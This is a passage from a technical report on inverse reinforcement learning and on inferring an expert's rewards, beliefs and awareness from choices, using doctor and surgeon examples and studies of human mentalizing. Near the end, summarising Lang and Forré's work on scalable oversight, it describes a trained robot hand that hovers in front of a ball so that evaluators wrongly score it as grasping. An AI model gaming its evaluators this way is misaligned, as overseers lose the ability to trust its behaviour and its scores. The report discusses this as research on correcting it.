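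The difference can affect predictions. Suppose a doctor with a β of 1 and a γ of 0.9 can refer a patient to either of two clinics. One offers a single treatment, and the other offers the same treatment and an equally good alternative. Under Ramachandran and Amir's version, she is indifferent between the clinics. Under Rust's, she refers the patient to the second clinic 65 per cent of the time, because something may come up that favours one treatment over the other. An observer who wrongly used Ramachandran and Amir's version could mistake her wish to keep options open for a preference for that clinic.

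Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a later method, also uses the soft V. It explains the variety in the expert's choices by assuming that the expert gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and Rust's assign the same probability to every possible record of states and actions if the bonus and the hidden influences are on matching scales. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about unpredictability for its own sake. They may well be right, but a record of choices can't show whether they are, because both models fit it equally well.

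### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even with the transitions, γ and β all known, the observer cannot recover the reward function. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and use it to build a new reward:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × Σ p(s′|s,a) × h(s′) − h(s)

To see what this does to behaviour, guess that the new value of each state is V(s) − h(s) and put the guess into the formula for Q:

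Q′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × Σ p(s′|s,a) × h(s′) − h(s) + γ × Σ p(s′|s,a) × (V(s′) − h(s′))

The terms in h(s′) cancel, which leaves Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − h(s). The Q-values of all actions in state s shift by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same and the expert's choices don't change. Subtracting h(s) from every Q-value in state s also subtracts h(s) from the soft value V(s), which confirms the guess.

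The expert gains γ × h(s′) from the extra terms on entering state s′ and loses h(s′) on leaving it. The loss is larger, but it comes one step later, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. The extra terms therefore give no route through the states an advantage over another, so the expert has no reason to change course.

Ng and colleagues described this family of rewards in 1999 as potential-based reward shaping. Kang reports that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that there is essentially no other ambiguity, so if two rewards produce the same choice probabilities under the same transitions and discount factor, some h turns one into the other. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With two actions in each of ten states, there are twenty rewards to find. The two probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the choice probabilities supply only ten independent numbers. The remaining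 ten degrees of freedom correspond to the ten values of h.

One reward in the family fits any expert. If the observer sets h equal to V, the new reward for an action becomes the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it, divided by β. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly. It describes a doctor who ignores the consequences of her actions and enjoys doing whatever she usually does. An observer who judged explanations only by their fit to her record would have no grounds to reject it.

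The ambiguity can matter greatly in practice. Suppose a patient with a chronic illness is either well or ill at each visit, and the doctor either treats or waits. The patient will be well at the next visit if she treats and ill if she waits. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.9.

In the first case, the doctor cares about health. She gets a reward of 2 at every visit where the patient is well and 0 where the patient is ill, whatever she does. The patient's next condition depends only on her action, so a well patient is worth exactly 2 units more to her than an ill one. Treating is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units more than waiting, and she treats 86 per cent of the time.

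Now let h be 2 when the patient is well and 0 when the patient is ill. Under the formula, her reward becomes 1.8 for treating and 0 for waiting, in either condition. These rewards describe a doctor who likes to treat, perhaps because the hospital pays her for it, and who gains nothing from her patient's health. She also treats 86 per cent of the time.

| | Cares about health | Likes to treat |
|---|---|---|
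| Reward for treating a well patient | 2 | 1.8 |
| Reward for waiting with a well patient | 2 | 0 |
| Reward for treating an ill patient | 0 | 1.8 |
| Reward for waiting with an ill patient | 0 | 0 |
| How often she treats while the drug works | 86% | 86% |
| How often she treats if the drug has no effect | 50% | 86% |
| How often she treats if the drug causes illness and waiting cures it | 14% | 86% |

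While the drug works, we cannot tell these two doctors apart, however many prescriptions we observe. If the illness changes and both doctors know it, they behave quite differently, because the shaping formula includes the transition probabilities. An h that cancels out under the old probabilities does not generally cancel out under the new ones.

A Bayesian observer's odds between the two doctors stay at their prior values, and the choice of prior may be hard to notice. Ng and Russell's original method selected the reward that made the expert's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir showed that this amounts to picking the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which favours rewards that are mostly zero. A Laplace prior falls exponentially with the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which is 4 for the doctor who cares about health and 3.6 for the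 one who likes to treat. With a scale of 1, the prior favours the second doctor by about 1.5 to 1, without using any information about medicine.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use least squares to pick one reward from the family of compatible rewards. They call it a representative of that family and do not claim it is the expert's own. That seems the right way to describe the result of any method that chooses a single reward without new evidence.

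### What it costs to narrow the answer

Economists usually choose an action in each state and assume that they know its reward. They call this the *anchor action*. In the bus-engine problem, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the analyst already knows what a new engine costs. When the anchor a₀ has a reward of zero, the value of each state satisfies an equation that contains no unknown rewards:

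V(s) = γ × Σ p(s′|s,a₀) × V(s′) − (1/β) × log P(a₀|s)

The observer solves this for V, uses the log ratios to find every Q, and subtracts the discounted future value to get the rewards. Suppose waiting is the anchor in the doctor's case. She waits 14 per cent of the time, so the last term adds 1.95. Since waiting leads to illness, V(ill) = 0.9 × V(ill) + 1.95, so V(ill) is about 19.5. The value when the patient is well is the same. The reward for treating is then 1.8 in both conditions.

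That answer is correct if the doctor likes to treat. But if she cares about health, her reward for waiting with a well patient is 2, so the anchor is false. The calculation still fits her behaviour perfectly, but it wrongly describes her as a doctor who likes to treat. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because it can accommodate any pattern of preference between actions. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang's description is fair as long as the environment stays the same, but once the drug stops working, the false anchor leads to a false prediction.

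Some anchors are more plausible than others. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on people who read serial fiction one episode at a time. The anchor there is giving up on the story, after which the reader gets no further reward from it. A similar anchor is harder to find for the doctor, because she still has a patient when she waits.

The observer can also restrict the form of the reward. If the observer assumes that it depends only on the patient's condition, the only doctor who fits the data is the one who cares about health, though the zero point of the reward remains unknown. If the doctor in fact likes to treat, the observer infers the wrong reward, and again it fits the data perfectly. The same assumption is essential to *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, a machine-learning method that tries to learn the reward and h separately. In a simulation that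 Rawat and Rust describe, researchers disabled two legs of a four-legged robot "ant". Using the reward this method had learned, the ant developed a new way of crawling, while an ant trained by a rival method failed completely. But Kang shows that the method's guarantee also requires actions whose outcomes are certain, a condition on how the states connect, and training that reaches an exact optimum.

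Observers also often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as side effects and cost, so they only have to estimate the weights. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that ten times as many demonstrations then cut the squared error in the weights to about a tenth. This measure of error largely discounts differences that barely affect behaviour. Even if no set of weights describes the expert exactly, the estimate approaches the best-fitting weights just as fast, so the observer can become very sure of a reward that the expert does not have.

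The problem gets worse if the expert's preferences change over time. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Shehab, Tercan and Ozay give the example of an agent that moves from one place to another. It may like the second place or dislike the first, and if its tastes can change, the same doubt arises at every step. The paper's algorithm provably finds the reward that changes as few times as possible while still fitting the behaviour. This is sensible if the doctor's preferences are stable apart from an occasional change of mind, but if they drift a little every week, the method will look for sudden changes that never happened.

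Better data can replace some of these assumptions. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the same expert in two environments with sufficiently different transitions. Watching the doctor before and after the drug begins to cause illness would be enough. A small change would help much less. If the drug's success rate fell from 100 to 95 per cent, the doctor who cares about health would treat 84.7 per cent of the time instead of 85.8, and the observer would probably need several thousand prescriptions to notice the difference.

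The observer must also assume that the doctor wants the same things in both environments and knows that the drug has changed. If she keeps treating, she may like to treat, or she may not know about the change, which is a problem of unknown beliefs.

Experts who plan different distances ahead provide a similar contrast. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Yao and colleagues (2024) that their choices can reveal both the reward and the discount factor. Suppose a temporary doctor on her last day gives no weight to later visits. If she is rewarded only when a patient is well at a visit she attends, she has no reason to prefer treating, and treats half the time. If she likes to treat, she does so 86 per cent of the time, as a permanent doctor would. The comparison works only if both doctors have the same reward, and people who take short posts may well have different priorities.

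### Predictions that do not depend on the answer

Ambiguity about the reward is less damaging than it first appears, because the observer can make some predictions about new circumstances without knowing which reward is right. Rawat and Rust point to results by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who show that these predictions are the same for every compatible reward.

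Predictions are most reliable when conditions stay the same. Ziebart and colleagues inferred a reward function from the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes they had held back. Google Maps has used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, and Rawat and Rust report that this improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. As long as the road network stays the same, any reward function in the right family would lead to the same routes.

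Some changes in the rewards are also safe. Suppose the hospital offers a bonus worth 1 unit to the doctor each time she waits, and the drug works as before. The bonus adds the same amount to both candidate rewards, so they still differ only by h. Under either reward, the advantage of treating falls from 1.8 units to 0.8, and she treats 69 per cent of the time. The observer must know how much the bonus is worth to her in these units, which brings back the problem of scale. Removing an option is also safe, because h affects all the actions in a state equally, so the gaps between the remaining actions stay the same.

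The observer can even work out how much better off the bonus makes the doctor when she starts with a given patient. Changing the reward by h shifts the value of that starting point by the same amount with and without the bonus, so the difference stays the same. But the observer cannot work out how much better off the doctor is with a well patient than with an ill one, because that difference is 2 units if she cares about health and zero if she likes to treat.

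The health service can therefore predict the effect of a bonus from her past prescriptions, but not what she would do if the drug stopped working. To predict that, it would need one of the extra assumptions or a record from a different environment. It also needs the correct discount factor and transitions, because every calculation here takes them as given.

### How people infer each other's preferences

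People face the same problem whenever they decide whom to trust. Stanley and colleagues cite earlier work, including Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), suggesting that observers infer from people's actions how much those people value different things. Their own Utility Bayesian Model applies this idea to generosity, using a softmax likelihood to update a prior on how much another person cares about their own payoff and about other people's.

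The researchers tested the model with a simple game. A chooser picks one of two options, each giving points to the chooser and to another player, who has no say. In the first experiment, 83 people watched four computer characters make choices and predicted what they would do next. One character cared equally about both players, and another cared only about itself. A third wanted to do well and the other player to do badly, and the last tried to lose points. A single choice was often poor evidence of a character's preferences, because the first three characters all took an option that gave both players more.

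Stanley and colleagues scored each model by the probability it gave to people's predictions. If all 83 participants made the full 160 predictions, the scores imply that the Utility Bayesian Model typically gave about 65 per cent to the prediction a person made. The researchers also tried more than 15,000 models that sorted characters into a few fixed types, and the best gave about 53 per cent. A model that never learned from the choices gave about 45 per cent, and one that used only the latest choice gave about 40 per cent.

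A coin toss would score 50 per cent, so the last two models were weak comparisons. The paper's own baseline for chance is even lower, at about 37 per cent. The comparison with fixed types is more informative. It supports the claim that people think of selfishness and generosity as matters of degree, at least when there are four characters and plenty of examples. But these scores measure how well the model predicts people's guesses, not how often the guesses were right.

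To test such an observer's accuracy, the researchers paired 945 simulated observers and choosers for 24 rounds, with new random payoffs each round. By the end, the observers' estimates of the choosers' generosity had a correlation of 0.89 with the true values. Towards the end of the game, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.95 for the most consistent choosers and 0.80 to 0.84 for the most erratic. The conditions were favourable, because the observers had a correct model of how choosers decide.

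The second experiment used real people as both choosers and predictors. In groups of four to eight, 73 undergraduates took turns in the two roles, with eight seconds for each response. The payoffs varied at random from 1 to 5 points. This mattered because in the usual version of the game, one person divides a fixed sum, so a chooser who dislikes being ahead behaves just like a generous one, since every point given away also narrows the gap.

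Most participants gave some positive weight to a stranger's payoff, but they weighted their own about nine times as heavily. Their first predictions showed that they expected this selfishness. They were less accurate about attitudes to inequality. Choosers disliked being ahead more than being behind, according to the estimates, while predictors expected the opposite.

The finding about inequality depends partly on the form of the utility function. Stanley and colleagues give an example with separate weights for a person's own payoff, the other player's payoff, dislike of being behind and dislike of being ahead. If each of these matters in proportion to its size, the observer can subtract 0.1 from the weights for one's own payoff and for being ahead, add 0.1 to the other two, and leave the utility of every option unchanged. Repeating this change could reverse which kind of inequality a person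 seems to dislike more, and testing with random payoffs would not reveal the mistake. The function that the researchers finally chose makes large inequalities matter more than proportionally, which helps to separate the weights. Their conclusions about being ahead and behind, and about the predictors being wrong, are therefore only as secure as their estimate of that curve.

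## Separating what the expert wants from what the expert believes

So far we have assumed the observer knows what the doctor expects each drug to do. An observer who doesn't know this has to infer both the doctor's beliefs and her preferences from the same actions, so a mistake about one leads to a matching mistake about the other.

A surgeon's decision whether to operate shows the problem. Let p be her probability that the operation will succeed. She operates when

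p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

The benefit is how much better the surgeon thinks a success is than leaving the patient alone, and the harm is how much worse she thinks a failure is. Suppose the observer learns that she is indifferent between operating and not operating. A doubtful surgeon who gives the operation a 0.5 probability of success and thinks the harm equals the benefit would be indifferent, because 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 × 1. A confident surgeon who gives it a 0.8 probability but thinks the harm is four times the benefit would also be indifferent, because 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. Any other probability between 0 and 1 also fits, given the right ratio of harm to benefit.

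Watching her treat more patients may not help. Suppose each patient has a scan, and both the surgeon and the observer know how strongly each result points to success. By Bayes' rule, her odds of success for a patient are her starting odds multiplied by the scan's likelihood ratio. She operates when these odds exceed the ratio of harm to benefit, which means that she operates when

likelihood ratio of the scan > (harm / benefit) / starting odds

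The doubtful surgeon starts with odds of 1 and has a harm ratio of 1, so her cutoff is 1. The confident surgeon starts with odds of 4 and has a harm ratio of 4, so her cutoff is also 1, and they operate on the same patients. The observer can learn the cutoff but can't work out both the starting odds and the harm ratio from it. If the surgeons make errors as softmax predicts, their error rates will differ somewhat, because the value of operating changes at different rates as the scans improve. But an observer who relied on this difference to tell them apart would be trusting the exact shape of a choice rule that nobody has checked.

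Context sometimes helps separate wants from beliefs. Baker describes a student, Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book badly enough to try. The second explanation would be more plausible at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday. If he was carrying a book due back the next day, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the drop box.

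### When a prize is worth more in some circumstances

The observer might try to measure the surgeon's beliefs with bets, as Ramsey proposed. Leonard Savage published a proof in 1954 that if a person's preferences among bets are consistent in certain ways, she chooses as though she had a utility for each outcome and a single set of probabilities for the states of the world. But the probabilities are unique, as this method requires, only if a given prize is worth the same to her in every state.

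Suppose the surgeon is indifferent between winning £100 if her patient lives and winning £100 if the patient dies. She seems to believe that the patient has a 0.5 probability of surviving. But she might feel so bad about profiting from a death that the money would be worth four times as much to her if the patient lived. Then her indifference means that p × 4 = (1 − p) × 1, where p is the probability she assigns to the patient surviving, so p is 0.2.

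The same ambiguity affects every bet. Take a bet that pays x_s in state s, and let p(s) be her probability for that state and u her utility. For any other set of probabilities q(s) that gives every possible state some chance,

Σ p(s) × u(x_s) = Σ q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] × u(x_s)

The left side is the surgeon's expected utility from the bet. The right side is the expected utility for someone with probabilities q whose utility in each state is p(s)/q(s) times hers. Both people assign the same expected utility to each bet, so they make the same choices, and even their softmax error rates match. Ramsey's bet on the late train has the same weakness, because it measures the traveller's belief only if she would enjoy the sun equally whether or not her train was late.

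Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983 that the observer also ask about hypothetical choices, such as which bet the surgeon would prefer if nine in ten such patients survived. Because the question fixes the probabilities, her answers show how much money is worth to her in each state, and the observer can then infer her own beliefs from her real bets. Jacques Drèze looked at people who can influence which state comes about. If a surgeon would rather learn which bet she holds before the operation than after it, she presumably thinks her effort affects the result, and her choices among such bets limit the beliefs and utilities she could have. Neither method works with an ordinary record of operations, because the first needs answers about imagined situations and the second needs a surgeon with unusual bets on her own patients.

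### Using what the expert could see

An observer can often see what caused someone's beliefs. For example, an observer who sees whether someone has looked behind a building can tell whether that person knows what is parked there or has to guess. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) used this fact in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, in a model called *Bayesian theory of mind*. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states to others.

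The model describes the agent with a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The agent sees only part of the world's state, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and uses those probabilities to plan an efficient way to get what it wants. The observer infers the agent's beliefs and desires together, with almost the same formula as AutoToM's. The main difference is that the observer here can also treat the situation as unknown and infer it from the agent's actions.

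In the main example, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spaces. The student can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building blocks his view of the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, sees the Lebanese truck behind the building, and goes back to the Korean one. He evidently prefers Korean food to Lebanese, so walking past the Korean truck made sense only if he hoped to find the Mexican one. People who saw this path judged that he liked the Mexican truck best and had thought it was probably there, although it never appeared on the screen.

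Sixteen people watched 78 animations like this one, with different paths, buildings and trucks. After each, they rated from 1 to 7 how much the student liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before he set off, that the far space held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The researchers left five animations out of the analysis because no belief or desire could make the student's path efficient. Leaving them out probably made the model look slightly more accurate, since animations of this kind produced most of the largest errors in Baker's earlier analysis of the experiment.

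The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones. In one, the student always knows where the trucks are, and in another, he doesn't mind how far he walks. The third leaves out the student's mental states and predicts the ratings from the direction in which he moves, using ten weights that the researchers fitted to the ratings. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings, on animations that the researchers had not used to fit that model.

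| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that leaves out the student's uncertainty predicts people's judgements of his desires less well than the full model, even though it still includes his desires. This supports the claim that people infer desires and beliefs together. The belief ratings alone are weaker evidence, because a simple model based on the direction of movement predicted them as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues fairly criticise the simple model because its predictions mostly fall into two clusters, with little variation inside each, but the belief ratings still don't show by themselves that people reason in a Bayesian way.

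The model's correlation of 0.91 with people's desire ratings reflects how well it predicted a few broad differences between types of animation. There were seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far space and coming back. Within a type, people's ratings hardly varied and the model's predictions were almost unrelated to them.

Beliefs were harder to infer than desires because actions reveal them less directly. Baker notes that reaching for a glass shows that someone wants a drink, but no movement shows as plainly what she thinks is in the glass. A student who goes straight to the Korean truck reveals something about his tastes but very little about what he thought was behind the building. When he does go to look, the strength of the belief we should attribute to him depends on details such as the length of the detour, since a long walk makes sense only if he had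 high hopes. People's belief ratings varied with these details, and the full model predicted that belief ratings would vary more than desire ratings.

As with the cartoon mouse, all these correlations show how people attribute beliefs and desires, not whether those attributions are correct. Baker and colleagues think such inferences may well be accurate when people walk towards food, because people probably plan short walks efficiently. They accept that observers may assume too much rationality in other situations.

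### Fitting a mistaken model of the world

The student knew how the campus worked and was unsure only about the trucks, but an animal may also be wrong about how its world works. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that an animal plans sensibly according to its own, possibly mistaken, model of a task. They then look for the model and the preferences that make its behaviour most probable.

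The method was developed for a task that neuroscientists use to study foraging. Food appears in two boxes and disappears from them at random. A redder box is more likely to contain food, but colour is an unreliable clue. The animal can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest in the middle. Walking and pressing carry a penalty, and resting brings a small reward. After opening a box, the animal knows that no food is left inside, so the probability it assigns to finding food there drops to zero and then rises again.

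The computer starts with a guess about the animal's model and costs. It uses that guess, along with what the animal had seen and done, to work out what the animal probably believed at each moment. It then adjusts the guess to make the animal's actions more probable, and repeats the two steps until the fit stops improving. The result is a single estimate of the model and costs, rather than the posterior over them that full Bayesian inference would give. The search can also stop at an estimate that fits better than similar ones but is not the best overall.

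Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated forager with false beliefs. Food appeared in one box with a probability of 0.15 at each step, but the forager assumed 0.2. It also thought food disappeared from that box twice as fast as it did. They report that the method recovered both the forager's costs and its mistaken model. The test shows that the method works when its assumptions are true, but they may not be true of a real animal.

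An observer can separate what the animal believes from how much it dislikes each action because the two affect behaviour at different moments. An animal that rarely returns to a box may think the food comes back slowly, or it may dislike the walk. Once it reaches the box, it has already made the walk, so how long it waits before pressing the button depends mostly on its beliefs and how much it dislikes pressing. The method also needs a record of every colour the animal saw. To use it on the doctor, an observer would have to know which trial results she had read and which sales talks she had attended.

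### Other ways to separate the two

Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's probabilities match the true frequencies. If an operation succeeds 80 per cent of the time and a surgeon is indifferent about performing it, an observer who makes this assumption concludes that she considers the harm of failure four times as large as the benefit of success. But if she believes that the operation succeeds only half the time, she considers the harm and the benefit equal, and the observer has mistaken her pessimism about the odds for caution. The assumption is safer for an expert who performs the same operation every week and sees the results than for one who performs it twice a year.

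The observer could instead use choices with known stakes. If an experimenter pays the surgeon as much for a correct "yes" as for a correct "no", and she cares only about the money, then being indifferent between the two answers means she assigns "yes" a probability of 0.5. But nobody has measured the stakes in her decisions about real patients.

The observer could also ask the surgeon for her probability. In "Measuring Expectations" (2004), the economist Charles Manski argued that researchers should collect such probabilities, because choices alone usually fit many combinations of expectations and preferences. If the surgeon is indifferent and says 0.8, the observer can calculate a harm ratio of 4. But small errors in the stated probability can change the ratio considerably. If she rounded up from 0.75, her ratio is 3, and if she rounded down from 0.85, it is 5.7. She might also act on a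 different probability from the one she gives in an interview.

An expert's choices from specially designed sets of options, or *menus*, can reveal her beliefs without anyone asking about them. Jay Lu's "Random Choice and Private Information" (2016) shows that if a person's choices vary only because she has private information, the pattern of variation reveals that information. Suppose a hospital could set the stakes so that a surgeon should operate only when she puts the probability of success above 0.3, then raise the cutoff to 0.5 and later to 0.7. If she operates on 90, 50 and 10 per cent of similar patients respectively, her estimate must lie between 0.3 and 0.5 for 40 per cent of them and between 0.5 and 0.7 for another 40 per cent. A surgeon with no private information would give all these patients the same probability, so she would switch from always operating to never operating at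 a single cutoff.

Lu's approach explains variation in the surgeon's choices by what she knows about her patients, whereas softmax explains it by random error. If some of her choices are slips, they add variation, and an observer using Lu's approach will overestimate how much she knows about her patients.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, use menus to study doctors who worry about blame. After a patient's condition becomes clear, someone may ask why the doctor didn't choose the treatment that would have worked best. In their model, she subtracts K times the expected gap between her chosen treatment and the best one on the menu, where K measures her fear of scrutiny. In their example, half the patients are type 1 and half are type 2, and the treatments have these values:

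| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

After seeing a diagnostic report, the doctor assigns type 1 a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4. If she makes the experimental treatment available, she uses it after a favourable report, and the average result improves from 6 to 6.5. But the best possible result in hindsight improves from 8 to 10, so her shortfall from it grows from 2 to 3.5. If K, the weight she gives this shortfall, is above 1/3, she does not make the treatment available.

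An observer who sees her exclude the treatment knows that she fears scrutiny but not how much. If the report were useless, so that type 1 always had a probability of 0.5, by the same calculation she would exclude the treatment whenever K was above 1/7. So she may be well informed and very afraid of blame, or poorly informed and only slightly afraid. Cheung and Wang prove that preferences among menus generally leave this ambiguity, and that adding her later choices from the menus removes it. The fear of scrutiny doesn't affect those later choices, because the best result in hindsight is the same whichever treatment she picks. With the experimental treatment available, the informed doctor would use it for half her patients and the uninformed doctor for all of them. The later choices therefore reveal her information, and combined with that, her choice of menu reveals K.

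### When looking is costly

Experts also decide how much information to collect. In economists' models of *rational inattention*, learning about the options has a cost, and people learn only as much as seems worthwhile. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that this leads to a modified softmax rule, which gives the following log ratio for two drugs:

log(P(old) / P(new)) = (U(old) − U(new)) / λ + log(P⁰(old) / P⁰(new))

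The unit cost of information is λ, so 1/λ takes the place of β. P⁰ is the doctor's average probability of choosing each drug, weighted by her prior over the cases that might come up. If the drugs are equally good for a patient but P⁰ is 0.9 for the old one, she prescribes the old drug to such patients 90 per cent of the time. With λ equal to 1, an observer using ordinary softmax would conclude that the old drug was worth 2.2 units more to her, even though the whole difference came from her expectations about other patients. If P⁰ is zero for the new drug, she never prescribes it, which is also what she would do if she had never heard of it.

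Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, ask what unlimited data on such choices could reveal. They get their strongest results when the observer knows that the decision maker's prior is correct. If the prior may be wrong, the observer can still recover some of the parts of the model that depend on recorded facts, provided that those facts vary enough. The observer can even recover the prior if there are no hidden differences between decision makers, but otherwise has to assume that it isn't too far from the truth. Doctors surely differ in ways that no hospital database records, so recovering their priors would require this milder form of rational expectations.

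### Separable in theory but not in practice

Proofs that assume unlimited data can give a false impression of what can be learned from a realistic sample. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) develops a way to measure how reliably a language model chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which corresponds to the precision β in this report. The method also estimates beliefs and utilities, with the utility of the worst outcome fixed at 0 and that of the best at 1.

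Helzner tested the method on simulated choosers whose beliefs, utilities and precision were known. The 90 per cent interval for precision contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulated data sets, the expected number. The intervals for beliefs and utilities remained wide. A choice depends on these two only through expected utility, which multiplies them together, so a change in one can almost cancel a change in the other. A standard calibration check did not reveal this problem, because an interval can be correctly calibrated and still be too wide to be very informative.

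Choices among gambles with stated probabilities don't depend on the chooser's own beliefs, so adding them should help. Helzner proves that such choices identify the utilities if the gambles are varied enough. But in simulations with the same total number of choices, replacing some of the uncertain choices with these gambles narrowed the intervals for utilities by less than 1 per cent.

Even an observer who knew the utilities exactly might not be able to recover the beliefs. In Helzner's model, beliefs depend on the features of each option. With three possible outcomes and five features, there are ten belief weights, and the observer cannot find them all from fewer than eleven different options.

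Helzner then applied the method to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each sorted insurance claims and chose between gambles on coloured balls in urns, while Helzner varied the *sampling temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. The estimates gave evidence that temperature affected precision in two of the four combinations of model and task. The evidence that beliefs and utilities are hard to separate comes from the simulated choosers, because nobody knows the true values for a real language model.

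### When the expert knows more than the observer

Judges and committee members often know things that the observer doesn't, and a surgeon who has examined a patient usually does. Her decision is then evidence about the patient as well as about her. Suppose the observer gives an operation a 0.8 chance of success, and the surgeon refuses to perform it. A surgeon with good judgement might refuse 90 per cent of the operations that would fail and 10 per cent of those that would succeed. By Bayes' rule, her refusal reduces the probability of success to 0.31. A more cautious surgeon might refuse the same share of the operations that would fail but 60 per cent of those that would succeed, in which case her refusal reduces the probability only to 0.73.

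If the observer thinks the surgeon is equally likely to be either kind, the probability of success falls to 0.61, and the probability that she is the cautious kind rises from 0.5 to 0.72. The observer learns about both the patient and the surgeon from one decision, but learns less about the patient than if the surgeon's preferences were known.

Milch and Koller (2000), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, automate this kind of reasoning. The user draws a diagram of what an agent can observe, what it can do and what it wants. A program computes the best action for each possible observation, then infers the observation from the agent's action. In their fictional crisis, Iraq may have tested whether an American vaccine protects against anthrax, while the United States has not. The United States starts with a probability of 0.8 that the vaccine works. It would be irrational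 for Iraq to buy anthrax unless it had found that the vaccine did not work. American satellites can't see the purchase, but they can see a fire at the old plant that Iraq would have to use to build a missile. A fire suggests that Iraq is building the missile, and so has bought anthrax after finding the vaccine ineffective. Seeing a fire therefore lowers the American probability that the vaccine works.

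The user can add other unknowns, such as whether Iraq tested the vaccine or how much it dislikes dealing with criminals. But Milch and Koller assume that everyone starts from the same prior, so people disagree only because they have seen different things. Under this assumption, temperament alone can't explain why one surgeon is doubtful and the other confident. They must have had different experiences, which the observer needs to include in the diagram.

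People are good at working out facts about the world from someone else's actions. In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 176 people the path of someone looking for lunch in a building with three halls. Each hall held an Afghan, a Burmese or a Colombian food cart. The viewers could not see the carts, but they knew that the person preferred Afghan to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one case, the person looked into the north hall, went to the west hall, then came back and ate in the north. The north cart must have been Burmese, because the person would have stopped at an open Afghan cart and would not have settled for Colombian food without checking the east hall. The west cart must have been Afghan and closed, because otherwise the person would have gone on to the east hall.

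Most viewers reached this conclusion. Across all paths, the Bayesian model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with people's judgements, compared with 0.61 for a model that used only the direction of movement. The correlation was 0.63 for a model in which the person already knew where everything was, and 0.46 for one in which walking took no effort. The viewers had an easier task than most observers do, because the researchers had told them what the person wanted.

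An observer who knows what someone believes can use that knowledge to infer what they value. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this idea to people who train AI systems by scoring their behaviour. It cites an early example in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, and the evaluators gave it good scores. A system trained to maximise these scores, with no correction for the evaluators' mistaken belief, would learn to put its hand in front of the ball.

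Lang and Forré propose to attach each score to what the evaluator thought had happened. They assume that the evaluator values certain features of behaviour and adds up those values, weighted by how strongly each feature seems to be present:

score = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (value of feature)

Suppose the features are "the hand is near the ball" and "the hand has grasped the ball", and an evaluator gives a score of 10 to a misleading video in which the hand is near the ball but only appears to grasp it. The evaluator believed both features were present, so their values add up to 10. If the evaluator gives a score of 1 to another video that plainly shows the hand near the ball without grasping it, then being near is worth 1 and grasping is worth 9. The behaviour in the misleading video therefore deserved a score of 1.

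Without the second video, the observer could not have divided the 10 points between the two features. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the available videos vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They accept that nobody can specify an evaluator's beliefs exactly, and suggest building an approximate model of them from a large AI model, though they have not tested this. An error in the modeled beliefs would carry over to the inferred values. For example, if the evaluator had noticed that the hand was not holding the ball and had given it 10 points for getting close, the observer would have wrongly credited most of those points to grasping.

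## Awareness of options and considerations

An observer who separates the doctor's beliefs from her preferences still assumes that she has an opinion about the new drug. She may not have one, because she has never heard of the drug or doesn't think of it in a busy clinic. Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that ordinary records of choices don't separate what people value from what they perceive.

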